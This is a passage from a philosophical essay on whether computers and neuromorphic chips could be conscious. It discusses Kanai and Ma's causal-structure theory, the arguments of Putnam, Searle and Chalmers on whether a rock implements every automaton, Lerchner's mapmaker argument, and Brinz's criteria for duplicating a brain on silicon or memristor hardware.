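An unfolded circuit has a separate part for each variable at each moment, so it needs six parts to cover times 0 to 2 and 2,002 to cover a thousand steps. It gives the right output for every input until it runs out of parts. But no single part corresponds to y, so matching the one intervention that clamps y in the original would require holding y₀, y₁, y₂ and all the later ones at 0 separately. Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that two systems can match in their inputs and outputs, not that they match in the fuller sense.

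A lookup table lists the output for every series of inputs. It has four rows for two inputs and more than a million for twenty. It has no part for y, so there is nothing to clamp. A recording has only the outputs of a single run, here 0, 0, 1. If the first input had been 0, the output at time 2 would have been 0, but the recording would still show 1.

| | Right output on the recorded run | Right output for other inputs | A single part that acts as y |
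|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unfolded circuit | Yes | Yes, up to a fixed number of steps | No |
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes, for every series it lists | No |
| Recording | Yes | No | No |

The case against the unfolded circuit is the weakest. Many simulation programs keep two copies of the state, reading from one while writing to the other, and swap them at every step. The value of y then moves back and forth between two places. If that is acceptable, it isn't obvious why y can't move to a new place at every step, as it does in the unfolded circuit. One difference is that the program keeps using the same two places, so it still has a loop, whereas no part of the unfolded circuit ever affects itself. Kanai and Ma leave open whether the loop matters for consciousness.

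They also exclude Olympia, by requiring that the parts responsible for the counterfactuals help to produce the system's present state. In the recurrent machine, the cell that someone would clamp, y, plays a part in every step. In Olympia, the arm produces each state, and the jammed copies of Klara supply the counterfactuals. Kanai and Ma say that idle parts fail their rule about responding to interventions, but it is hard to see why, because pulling out one of Olympia's blocks has regular effects. The separate requirement about producing the present state does exclude the copies, but it may exclude too much. Many of the brain's synapses carry no signal in any given second, and it would be strange if they dropped out of its causal structure until the next spike arrived.

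### Would an ordinary computer qualify?

Kanai and Ma's result is conditional on consciousness depending only on this kind of organization. They work the theory out only for systems with a finite number of states that change in separate steps and involve no chance. A brain appears to change continuously and is noisy, so they don't claim to cover brains.

They also offer an approximate version, since no machine would match a brain exactly. If the two structures differ by less than some small amount ε, the experiences differ by less than L × ε, where L measures how sensitive experience is to structure. This follows only if such an L exists, so that a slight change in structure never causes a great change in experience, and nobody knows whether that is true.

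Kanai and Ma say that an ordinary stored-program computer "may or may not" qualify. The two-variable system shows why. If x is 0, y is 1 and the input is 0, the next state should be x = 1, y = 0. A processor that changes one value at a time first saves the old x elsewhere, then copies y into x, and finally works out the new y from the saved x and the input. Just before that last operation, memory holds x = 1, y = 1. In the original system, that state with an input of 0 would repeat itself, but the computer goes on to x = 1, y = 0. The stored x and y therefore determine what comes next only if we ignore the moments when the processor is partway through a step.

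A similar problem arises with interventions. A technician can overwrite y, which matches a clamp on the original, but can also change the stored instruction from XOR to AND, which matches nothing in the original. Because the translation has to be one-to-one, a single unmatched intervention breaks it. Kanai and Ma say that a system's own physical organization, not an observer's choice, should determine which interventions count. Changing an instruction is as physical as changing y, and stored-program computers are built to allow it.

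An ordinary computer counts as realizing the two-variable system if we describe it only by its finished steps and changes to the stored values. Under that description, it could in principle also realize a finite, step-by-step model of a brain. But it fails even for two variables if the description includes everything that someone could do to the machine at any moment. Kanai and Ma accept clocked memory cells as a realization of their example, although the example has no clock, so they must favour something like the first description.

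IIT has an exclusion rule for choosing between such descriptions. Kanai and Ma object that treating a computer's hardware elements as the units is itself a choice made by an outside observer, since a unit might be some combination of elements. They also allow that one system could support consciousness at more than one scale. But they have no rule of their own for choosing the scale, which they acknowledge is an open problem.

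## One physical process read as several computations

Kanai and Ma want a machine's own physical organization to determine which computation it performs. Lerchner thinks this is impossible because, in his view, a machine performs a computation only relative to someone who interprets it. His example is a device that steps through a series of stable voltages, say 1, 2, 3 and 4 volts. Someone who reads them as the notes C, D, E and F gets a rising tune. Someone who reads 1 volt as F, 2 as E, 3 as D and 4 as C gets the same tune backwards. A third person can read them as share prices of 101, 102, 103 and 104 dollars. Lerchner calls this the melody paradox. The laws of electricity fix the voltages, but nothing about the voltages makes one reading the right one.

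If the same is true of every computation, computational functionalism has a problem, because whether a machine has a toothache can't depend on which codebook someone uses to interpret it.

### A rock that runs a traffic light

The philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed to prove, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system, such as a rock, is affected by its surroundings. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) examines the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* and rejects it.

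A simple traffic light is an automaton with three states. Once a minute it changes from red to green, green to amber, or amber to red. Suppose a rock in the morning sun is at 20.0 degrees at 9:00 and warms by a tenth of a degree every minute. Let "red" mean that the rock is at 20.0 or 20.3 degrees, "green" 20.1 or 20.4, and "amber" 20.2 or 20.5. From 9:00 to 9:05 the rock then goes through red, green, amber, red, green and amber, changing state in the same order and at the same rate as the traffic light.

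The trick would work for any other automaton. Once we know which states it goes through, we can label the rock's states to match. Putnam's own example is an automaton that switches between two states for seven minutes. He labelled the rock's total physical state instead of its temperature. He argued that changing light and gravity from outside always affect the rock, so its total state never repeats and no state needs two labels. If some automaton describes a human mind, the rock implements it too, and a computational functionalist would have to say that the rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the foundation for a theory of mind.

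In 1990, Searle similarly claimed that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some series of their movements should match the program's steps. He concluded that computation isn't part of physics and that a thing computes only relative to an observer.

### Clouds and buttons

Chalmers objects that the labels fit only what happened that morning. To implement the traffic light, the rock must always go from a "red" state into a "green" one, however it got into the "red" state. He doesn't object that "20.0 or 20.3 degrees" is an unnatural state, because he doubts that anyone can objectively separate natural states from unnatural ones.

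This would be false if a cloud covered the sun at 9:02 and the rock cooled from 20.2 degrees to 20.1, because green would then follow amber, which never happens in the traffic light. Putnam argued that each state of the rock determines the next, but he took for granted what the surroundings would do during the next minute. Chalmers says Putnam can't assume this, because the present state is supposed to bring about the next one.

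The rock also doesn't do what the traffic light would have done on a different morning. Suppose the light now has a pedestrian button, and changes from green to amber only if someone has pressed it in the past minute. On this morning, people press it just after 9:01 and just after 9:04.

| Time | Rock | Label | Traffic light that morning | Traffic light if nobody had pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
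| 9:00 | 20.0° | Red | Red | Red |
| 9:01 | 20.1° | Green | Green | Green |
| 9:02 | 20.2° | Amber | Amber | Green |
| 9:03 | 20.3° | Red | Red | Green |
| 9:04 | 20.4° | Green | Green | Green |
| 9:05 | 20.5° | Amber | Amber | Green |

The labels match the traffic light perfectly that morning. If nobody had pressed the button, the light would have stayed green, but the rock would still have warmed to 20.2 degrees, which is labeled amber. Chalmers says that Putnam has reproduced only the automaton's trace, the list of states it goes through on one run. The molecules in Searle's wall might likewise match a session in which someone types "Dear Sir", but if the person had typed "Dear Madam", the molecules wouldn't have moved differently to match.

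In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, arguing that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running its program. This is a problem for functionalists only if the trace is enough for experience. Maudlin's thesis that experience depends only on the activity at the time gives some reason to think it is. But the functionalist can answer as in the case of Olympia. The same circuit that changes the traffic light would have responded to the button, so its activity differs from the rock's even on a morning when both go through the same list of colours.

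### A watch with a memory

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument to see how much of it can be saved. We can replace the rock with a diver's watch, which keeps running in any weather and has a ring around its face that stays where someone turns it. If we label the watch's minutes red, green and amber in turn, clouds no longer affect the sequence. The ring accounts for states that the automaton never reaches on a given run. If the traffic light has a fault mode, in which it only flashes amber, we can let position 1 of the ring stand for the normal cycle and position 2 for the fault mode, where alternate minutes are labelled "on" and "off". If someone had turned the ring to 2, the watch would have gone through the fault mode correctly.

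So the watch implements the traffic light that has no button. A watch with a clock that never repeated and a ring with enough positions could implement any automaton that takes no input. Chalmers accepts this and concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each of their states has only one possible next state, whereas a person would have thought and acted differently if the day had gone differently.

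Pressing a button does nothing to the watch, so the watch doesn't implement the traffic light with a button. But we could add a memory that records every press. Each history of presses then has its own state, and we can label that state with the colour the light should show after that history. The watch with this memory satisfies the definition for every possible input.

Chalmers shows how strange this is by comparing two machines. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while the other works out at length whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If we add a dial and a record of its inputs to the first machine, it counts as implementing the second, although it never does any arithmetic. Similarly, any two people who behaved alike would implement the same automaton, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record what happened to them.

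His solution is to define a state as a list of values, each belonging to a different region of the device. The rule gives the next value of each part, and the device must follow it for every combination of values. A machine that really tests for primes might keep the number in one place and the divisor it is trying in another. A technician could change the divisor from 5 to 7 without touching the number, and the machine would then divide by 7. The machine that only gives 0 and keeps a record has no part that holds a divisor, so it does not meet this requirement.

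Labels can get around even this requirement, but only if every part records what all the others have done. The system must then grow at each step by a factor equal to the number of parts. With three parts, the records would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after a hundred steps. With a part for each of the 127,400 neurons in the fly model, the system would be 16 billion times larger after two steps. Chalmers thinks such a system is probably physically impossible. He would still like to rule it out in principle, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each kind of step, but he leaves this for later work.

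He also worries that requiring a separate region for each part may be too strict, since many computers move a value to wherever there is free space. Neither problem implies that the rock has a mind. Putnam and Searle would be right if computing meant only that a thing's states could be labelled to match a program, but a computational functionalist can require more.

### Two readings of one gate

A device that meets these conditions may still implement more than one computation. For example, a logic gate may have a high output voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. If low stands for 1 and high for 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so this is an OR gate. Both readings are correct for all four combinations of inputs, so changing the voltages will never show that either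 is wrong.

Chalmers agrees that a single device can implement several computations, and says that in this weak sense an observer can choose how to describe it. Whether a description is true doesn't depend on the observer. Chalmers suggests that if a powerful future computer ran two complex AI programs at once, we should expect it to have two minds.

The two readings of the gate differ only in what they call the voltages. The same input voltages produce the same output voltage under either reading, so the causal structure is the same. The readings of the voltages as notes and as prices also differ only in their names. A functionalist who thinks that experience depends on how the voltages affect one another can therefore ignore the names.

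A gate with three voltages is a harder case. Suppose its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count low and medium as 0 and high as 1, it is an AND gate. If we count low as 0 and medium and high as 1, it is an OR gate. The two readings ignore different physical differences, and each describes a different pattern that is really there. Lerchner has this sort of case in mind when he adds that someone who divided the voltages in his example more coarsely or more finely would see only noise. The functionalist has to say whether the coarser patterns matter for experience or only the full pattern of three voltages. This is the problem of scale that Kanai and Ma left open, and requiring separate parts doesn't solve it.

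Piccinini's mechanistic account helps with some of these cases. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to change certain states according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between the states, such as high and low, and not on what they are made of. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, calls this medium-independence. A rock has no such function, so it computes nothing. The states also don't have to represent anything, so nobody needs to interpret them as notes or prices. On this account, it makes sense to ask what the three-voltage gate is connected to. If it controls a lamp that lights only when the output is high, the difference between low and medium doesn't affect the lamp, and the gate works as an AND gate.

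Lerchner replies that Piccinini's account still relies on an interpreter, only less visibly. He accepts that a mechanism can settle into stable states, but says that a person still groups those states into symbols. He cites the philosopher Mark Sprevak, who says that someone must still specify from outside which states are relevant.

The lamp is a good answer to this. An engineer chose it, but once it is connected, it stays dark at low and medium even when nobody who knows about it is there. If the gate were also connected to a buzzer that sounds at medium and high, it would work as an AND gate for the lamp and an OR gate for the buzzer. These are two computations, and neither depends on an observer. Something similar may happen in a brain, where one neuron sends signals to many others that don't all respond in the same way.

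Sprevak thinks Putnam's and Searle's arguments refute the simplest theory, on which matching states are enough for computation. He says more demanding theories can escape the arguments, but each has a drawback. Piccinini's theory has to explain where functions come from. If a thing gets its function from its designer or from evolution, an exact copy of a laptop that formed by chance would do everything the laptop does without computing anything. If consciousness also required computation, an exact copy of a conscious brain that formed by chance would feel nothing, which is hard to believe. A thing's function could instead depend on what it does now, but the theory would then have to explain which of the thing's many effects count as its function.

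In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) suggests that context can settle how to describe a system computationally. Once it has, the claim that the system implements a particular computation is as nontrivial as anyone could reasonably want. This suits an engineer testing a chip, but it doesn't help a computational functionalist, because whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on the context in which others describe them.

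### The mapmaker

Lerchner uses the melody paradox as part of a longer argument that computation can't produce consciousness. In order, the argument goes:

1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously. They can settle at stable levels, but they don't come divided into symbols.
2. Dividing them into a fixed set of symbols takes an agent who has experiences.
3. So a physical process counts as a computation only if there is already a conscious agent.
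4. So consciousness comes before computation, and computation can't produce it.

Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker. In his example, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it doesn't affect the computation because the mapmaker has decided to count both voltages as the same symbol. He thinks the mapmaker needs experience because symbols stand for concepts, and concepts come from experience. People get the concept of red by seeing many red things and picking out what they have in common. They then choose an arbitrary mark or voltage to stand for it.

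A computer program can sort pictures by colour without anyone telling it which ones are red. Lerchner argues that such a program only finds a cluster of similar numbers, and that the cluster isn't a concept of red without the experience of red.

The second step is the weakest. A gate in a chip gives almost the same output for 2.0 volts as for 2.1, whether or not anyone is watching, so grouping the two voltages together doesn't depend on an observer. The mapmaker still has to decide that this voltage is called "1", or that it stands for red, but a functionalist doesn't need either decision. Chalmers's conditions for implementing a computation mention only states and what they cause. Lerchner may be right that someone has to give symbols their meanings, but computational functionalists can base consciousness on the causal structure instead.

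Lerchner's argument does work against anyone who thinks a computer is conscious because of what its symbols mean to its users. On that view, the computer would lose its experiences when the last person who could read its output died. Functionalists should agree that this is absurd. Some of them talk about information as if it were an ingredient of the machine, and Lerchner is right to ask them what it consists of.

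Even if the first three steps were true, the fourth wouldn't follow for computers. Engineers were conscious before they built computers, so they could have supplied the symbols, and the resulting computation might then have produced a second consciousness. Consciousness would have to precede itself only if the first conscious brains became conscious by computing, because no earlier mapmaker existed to make their activity a computation.

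Lerchner has to explain how the first mapmaker could divide up the world without another mapmaker having divided it up first. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, not a little reader inside the brain, and that its metabolism filters its continuous surroundings into distinct states. But if an organism's physical workings can do this without an interpreter, he needs a reason why a chip's can't. He could say that metabolism, or something like it, goes with experience and that a chip's workings don't. That may be true, but it is a claim about which physical processes are conscious, much like Seth's. But Lerchner means his argument to settle the question without a full theory of consciousness, by looking only at what computation is.

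### Voltages and meanings

Lerchner's remark that a logic gate switches because of a voltage, not because something hurts, is part of another argument, which uses a distinction between vehicle causality and content causality. A symbol's vehicle is the physical thing that carries it, such as a voltage, and its content is what it stands for. The gate is an example of vehicle causality. Content causality would require the gate to switch because of what the voltage meant.

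He starts with someone saying "I am in pain". Saying it moves air, so it is a physical event, and according to the widely held principle of causal closure, physical events have physical causes. If the pain makes the person speak, then it must be something physical that can have effects. In a computer, he says, the voltages cause all the output. The machine would print "I am in pain" even if its symbol for pain stood for the price of wheat or for nothing.

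As the example of the chloride channel suggested, this would count against brains too, unless pain is itself part of the brain's physical activity, as Lerchner thinks it is. In that case, when the ions make someone cry out, the pain does too. This is reasonable for brains, but a functionalist can say the same about a computer. If pain is physical activity with a certain organization, and the computer's voltages have that organization, then the pain makes the computer cry out through those voltages. Lerchner thinks voltages in a chip are the wrong sort of activity to be pain, but the distinction between vehicles and contents can't show this, because the vehicles cause the behavior in both brains and computers.

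The possibility that a computer's symbols stand for nothing also matters less than it seems. Someone who hallucinates a dog in the corner may shout at it, and their neurons would do the same things if a real dog had set them off in the same way. There is no dog for the experience to be about, but nobody concludes that the person is having no experience.

### Wetness, neural networks and clocks

Functionalists sometimes say that consciousness emerges from a complex enough computation, as wetness emerges from many water molecules. Lerchner replies that wetness comes from what the molecules physically do, whereas a description never becomes the thing it describes, however complex it gets. He is right about descriptions, but a computer running a program is a physical process, so functionalists can say that consciousness emerges from what the computer's parts do. They would still need to show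 that it does, because the comparison with water doesn't show it.

Others object that modern neural networks don't work with symbols, because they use long lists of values that seem to vary continuously. Lerchner answers that the computer stores each value as a floating-point number, which has a finite set of possible patterns, about 4.3 billion if it is 32 bits long. This is a good reply to the objection about continuity, but it doesn't count against the functionalist view that a machine with separate steps could be conscious.

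Lerchner says the same about analog machines, including future chips that calculate with continuous charges. He says that as soon as someone picks out a charge as a result, a mapmaker has turned it into a symbol. He compares such chips to a clock with hands, which is only metal parts in motion and tells the time because someone reads a certain angle of the hands as three o'clock. That is true of a clock that only has hands, but in a clock tower, the wheels that move the hands also release a hammer, so the bell rings three times at three o'clock whether or not anyone reads the clock.

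## Chips with physical neurons

The analog chips that Lerchner compares to a clock are one kind of neuromorphic hardware. The engineer Carver Mead introduced the word "neuromorphic" in 1990 for electronic circuits organized like a nervous system, with many small connected parts instead of one processor and one memory. The word now covers machines that work in very different ways, including many that still calculate the behavior of their neurons.

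SpiNNaker2 is a design for up to 10 million small processors, each of which computes the equations for many neurons. Intel's Loihi 2 has special circuits for updating neurons and stores their values in nearby memory. Both are digital, so they still represent a neuron's voltage as a binary number. The neurons no longer all share a single multiplier, but each processor or core still updates its neurons in turn.

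One part of an analog neuromorphic chip has a neuron's voltage, or a scaled version of it, so the chip doesn't have to calculate that voltage.

### A neuron made of transistors

Mahowald and Douglas (1991), in *A silicon neuron*, described a circuit that fires much as a cell from the cortex does. A capacitor takes the place of the membrane. In a living cell, sodium channels open as the voltage rises, so the circuit needs a current that also grows with the voltage. According to Douglas and Mahowald's patent, *Silicon neuron*, it gets one from a pair of transistors that share a fixed current. One transistor receives a constant voltage, which sets the threshold, and the other receives the capacitor's voltage, V. The second transistor's share of the current is

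share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V − V_threshold) / s))

In a typical circuit, s is about 36 millivolts. The share is a half at the threshold, about 80 per cent at 50 millivolts above it, and about 20 per cent at 50 millivolts below it. The same formula, with a smaller s, describes how many of a cell's sodium channels are open at a given voltage. Mahowald and Douglas could build the circuit efficiently because silicon and cell membranes have this physics in common.

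The share controls a current that charges the capacitor. A higher voltage therefore brings more current, which raises the voltage further, and a spike begins. A delayed copy of the voltage then shuts this current off and turns on another, which drains the capacitor as potassium does a cell. In the simulated neuron described at the start, no voltage in the computer had to rise by three millivolts. In the silicon neuron a voltage does rise, and anyone with a probe can measure it. (It rises about ten times as far as a real neuron's.)

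The current consists of electrons, though, and the chip contains no sodium or calcium. Where a model needs a calcium concentration, Douglas and Mahowald represent it with the voltage on another capacitor, and they treat the transmitter at a synapse in the same way. So the silicon neuron has a real voltage, as the cell does, but only represents the cell's chemicals.

### A synapse made of a resistor

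A memristor is a resistor whose conductance depends on the current that has passed through it. In many types, a strong pulse moves atoms inside a thin film and widens or narrows a conducting path, which then keeps its new width. A weak pulse can pass without changing the path. This makes memristors good candidates for artificial synapses, which have to hold a connection strength and sometimes change it.

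*Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) explains how an array of memristors can store a network's weights as resistances and multiply by them. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is its conductance times the voltage across it. In *Scaled Hippocampus-inspired Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Memristive Hardware*, Kilgore, Kopsick and colleagues (2026) set their memristors to about 333 microsiemens and read them at 0.3 volts, which gives about 100 microamperes. If a second memristor with half that conductance feeds the same wire, it adds 50 microamperes, so the wire carries 150. To get the same result, an ordinary computer would have to fetch both weights from memory and send them through its multiplier and adder.

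Kilgore and colleagues used 18,316 memristors as the synapses of a small network modelled on the hippocampal region CA3. The system simulated the network's 179 neurons with equations, sent a voltage to the memristors whenever a neuron fired, and converted the resulting current back into a number. This is the reverse of the dynamic clamp, in which the neuron was real and the synapse was calculated. The memristors' conductance stayed fixed, so the network didn't learn. Each reading of the memristors had a delay of a tenth of a second, and the whole run took ten days.

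### What a chip has to share with a brain

Johannes Brinz's *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* explains what would make such a machine a duplicate of a brain. Brinz says a scientific model consists of mathematics and an interpretation, which specifies the measurable property each variable stands for and the physical processes that make the variables change. Only the mathematics applies to a simulation, but the whole model applies to a duplicate, as it does to the original.

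Whether something is a duplicate therefore depends on the model. The silicon neuron duplicates a cell relative to a model that includes only capacitance, voltage and current, but it is a simulation relative to one that includes sodium ions. In Brinz's example, an artificial heart of metal and ceramic duplicates a heart in models of blood flow, while a heart printed from human tissue duplicates one in models of anatomy, even though it can't function as a heart.

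Brinz takes his criteria for brains from Izhikevich and Edelman's model, which includes dopamine. The table lists all six criteria and how they apply to three kinds of machine.

| A duplicate needs | Ordinary computer | Digital neuromorphic chip | Memristor chip with analog neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast numbers of parts with the measurable properties of neurons and synapses | No | No | Some of the properties, but too few parts |
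| Neurons with spiking voltages | No, only numbers | No, only digital messages | Yes |
| Processes based on ion transport | No | No | No, though ions move inside some memristors |
| Synapses that depend on dopamine and enzymes | No | No | No |
| Synapses that change over short and long periods | Only as numbers | Only as numbers | Yes, with suitable memristors |
| The right connections between parts | No, values meet in the processor | Partly, through a shared network | Yes, if the network is small |

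Brinz says that no existing neuromorphic computer comes close to meeting all six criteria, although separate devices meet nearly all of them individually. For example, the silicon neuron has spiking voltages, and the plastic synapse described earlier responds to dopamine. For the first criterion, he cites SpiNNaker2, which he says has up to 10 million hardware neurons. That looks like a mistake, because the 10 million are processors, and a processor that stores a neuron's voltage as a number doesn't have that voltage.

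He makes a possible exception for the last criterion, the connections. A cortical neuron may receive thousands of connections, and wires on a chip take up room. BrainScaleS, a system with analog neurons, puts many circuits on one uncut disc of silicon. According to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026), each of its chips can receive signals from at most 224 routing sources. If a network needs a chip to receive signals from 280, the chip loses every synapse from 56 of them.

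### Duplicating only the computation

A functionalist may not want to duplicate dopamine, so Brinz also asks what it takes to duplicate a computation. The material no longer matters, so a magnetic AND gate duplicates an electronic one, and he counts a teaching device made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys as a duplicate of a very small neural network. But he still requires the duplicate to have a measurable property that grows and shrinks in proportion to each variable, and parts that act directly on their neighbours.

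A memristor chip can meet both conditions. When a weight doubles, so does the conductance that stores it. A digital computer fails the first condition because nothing in its memory doubles when a number does. It stores the number 1 with seven of 32 capacitors charged, and the number 2 with only one charged.

An opponent can reply that "representing 2" is a higher-level property of the capacitors, as temperature is a higher-level property of molecules. Brinz answers that a hotter object differs physically from a colder one whichever scale we use, whereas a pattern of charges represents 2 only because of the code engineers chose. With another code, the same pattern could represent a smaller number.

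The engineers chose the code, but they also built it into the machine. A circuit compares each stored voltage with the threshold, and it ranks the pattern for 2 above the pattern for 1 even if nobody remembers the code. If someone changed the code but not the circuit, the simulated neurons would fire at the wrong times. So the order of the numbers makes a physical difference inside the computer, although no single physical quantity there rises in proportion to the simulated voltage.

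Brinz adds that the capacitors for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those for two unconnected ones. That is true of the capacitors, but changing the value stored for one neuron changes the value stored for the other only if the neurons are connected, as the example of A and B showed.

The simulation might instead contain virtual neurons with virtual voltages. Chalmers has argued that virtual objects are real, and a virtual voltage could rise in exact proportion. Brinz replies that a virtual voltage is still not a voltage, which Chalmers accepts, so virtual neurons can't duplicate the brain's biology. Brinz also objects to using them for computations, citing doubts about whether virtual events cause anything and a later argument of Beisbart's. Beisbart argues that the same calculation could simulate a forest fire or an epidemic, so it can't determine whether the virtual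 objects are trees or patients. This works against virtual trees, but it is a strange objection to a virtual computation, because if the material of a computation doesn't matter, it shouldn't matter whether its parts are trees or patients.

No two physical things match perfectly, but Brinz argues that a duplicate only has to stay within the model's margin of error. Kilgore and colleagues' experiment shows that a less exact part can give a better match. When they simulated their network with perfect memristors, its rhythm got weaker, because fitting the network onto the chip had made the connections too uniform. With the real, noisy memristors, the network came closer to the original.

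The dependence on models is harder to accept for consciousness. Brinz defends it by arguing that anything short of a perfect copy requires someone to choose which details are relevant. He also denies that his account would make Germany a duplicate of Portugal just because a forest fire in one can duplicate a fire in the other under a model that ignores everything else in both countries. The model is about fires, he says, and supports no conclusions about countries. By the same reasoning, Izhikevich and Edelman's model is about neurons and synapses, and it supports no conclusions about experience unless someone adds a theory that connects the two. People could therefore still disagree about whether a chip that met all six criteria felt anything.

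### How big these machines are

The largest neuromorphic computers simulate their neurons digitally. In 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips and more than two billion neurons. The previous record holder, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*. Both have far fewer neurons than a human brain, which has 86 billion.

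Zhejiang University compares Darwin Monkey to a macaque's brain only by number of neurons. Each chip supports about 2.35 million neurons and just over 100 million synapses, or roughly 43 synapses per neuron. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) puts the cortex at about ten billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, or 10,000 per neuron. Darwin Monkey runs on 2,000 watts, or about a millionth of a watt per neuron. That is some 4,000 times what a neuron in the brain uses.

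Memristor systems are far smaller. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* proposes a chip with one memristor per synapse, but nobody has built it yet. At that ratio, a cortex would need more than five billion times as many memristors as Kilgore and colleagues used.

### What each view predicts

Suppose engineers built an analog chip with a physical part for every neuron and synapse in someone's brain, connected in the same way. Suppose also that an ordinary computer simulated the same brain and produced the same spikes as the chip.

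According to integrated information theory, the ordinary computer would not have the brain's experience, but the chip might. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) say that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious "in the same sense as we are", and they don't think it would also have to be biological.

The theory doesn't favour every chip sold as neuromorphic. In some, such as Loihi 2, many neurons share a core, so their influences still pass through common circuits. Bottlenecks of this kind broke up the 117-unit computer. Even for the analog chip, someone would have to show that the transistors and capacitor of each silicon neuron form a single irreducible unit. Their feedback on one another makes that plausible, but nobody has done the calculation for a chip of this size.

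For a computational functionalist, both machines are conscious if both have the right organization, so the difference between them need not matter. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that, on this view, even a virtual machine running on other hardware could have that organization.

Functionalists who think an ordinary computer lacks the brain's causal powers might still accept that an analog chip has them. Kanai and Ma require each relevant intervention on the brain to have a counterpart in the machine. A stored-program computer has trouble meeting this requirement because it spends time partway through a step. An analog chip has no such moments, so someone can hold a silicon neuron's voltage fixed at any time, as a physiologist can hold a cell's. However, Kanai and Ma's theory doesn't yet cover machines that change continuously. They also say that analog machines still need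 to be evaluated if consciousness depends on physics that no digital computer can calculate.

A biological naturalist can accept that the chip has real voltages but doubt that they are enough. On Seth's view, the chip may need a metabolism as well. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) similarly argues that a system has causal power of its own only if its material maintains itself against the tendency to run down, a requirement that integrated information theory doesn't include. A silicon neuron can work again after years without power, whereas a living neuron starts to die within minutes without oxygen. Biological naturalists still need to show how this difference bears on experience.

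Chemical signalling is another reason for biological naturalists to doubt these chips. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), points out that neuromorphic designs resemble brains only if we count spikes and ignore the chemistry. Like McLean, she thinks evolution would not have favoured using extra resources for processes that could run on other materials, and she concludes that hardware with a brain's abilities and efficiency will probably need living cells. Her argument concerns cognition and what is practical to build, so it gives no reason to think that a chip which did the same work a thousand times less efficiently would feel nothing.

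Some engineers already use living cells in computer hardware. In August 2026, IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* reported on a prototype in Singapore with about 16 million human neurons, grown from stem cells and spread over twenty chips. The equipment supplies the neurons with nutrients, and they last about six months. They have the ions, chemistry and metabolism that silicon lacks. A biological naturalist needn't conclude that the rack is conscious, since yeast also has a metabolism and few people think yeast is conscious.
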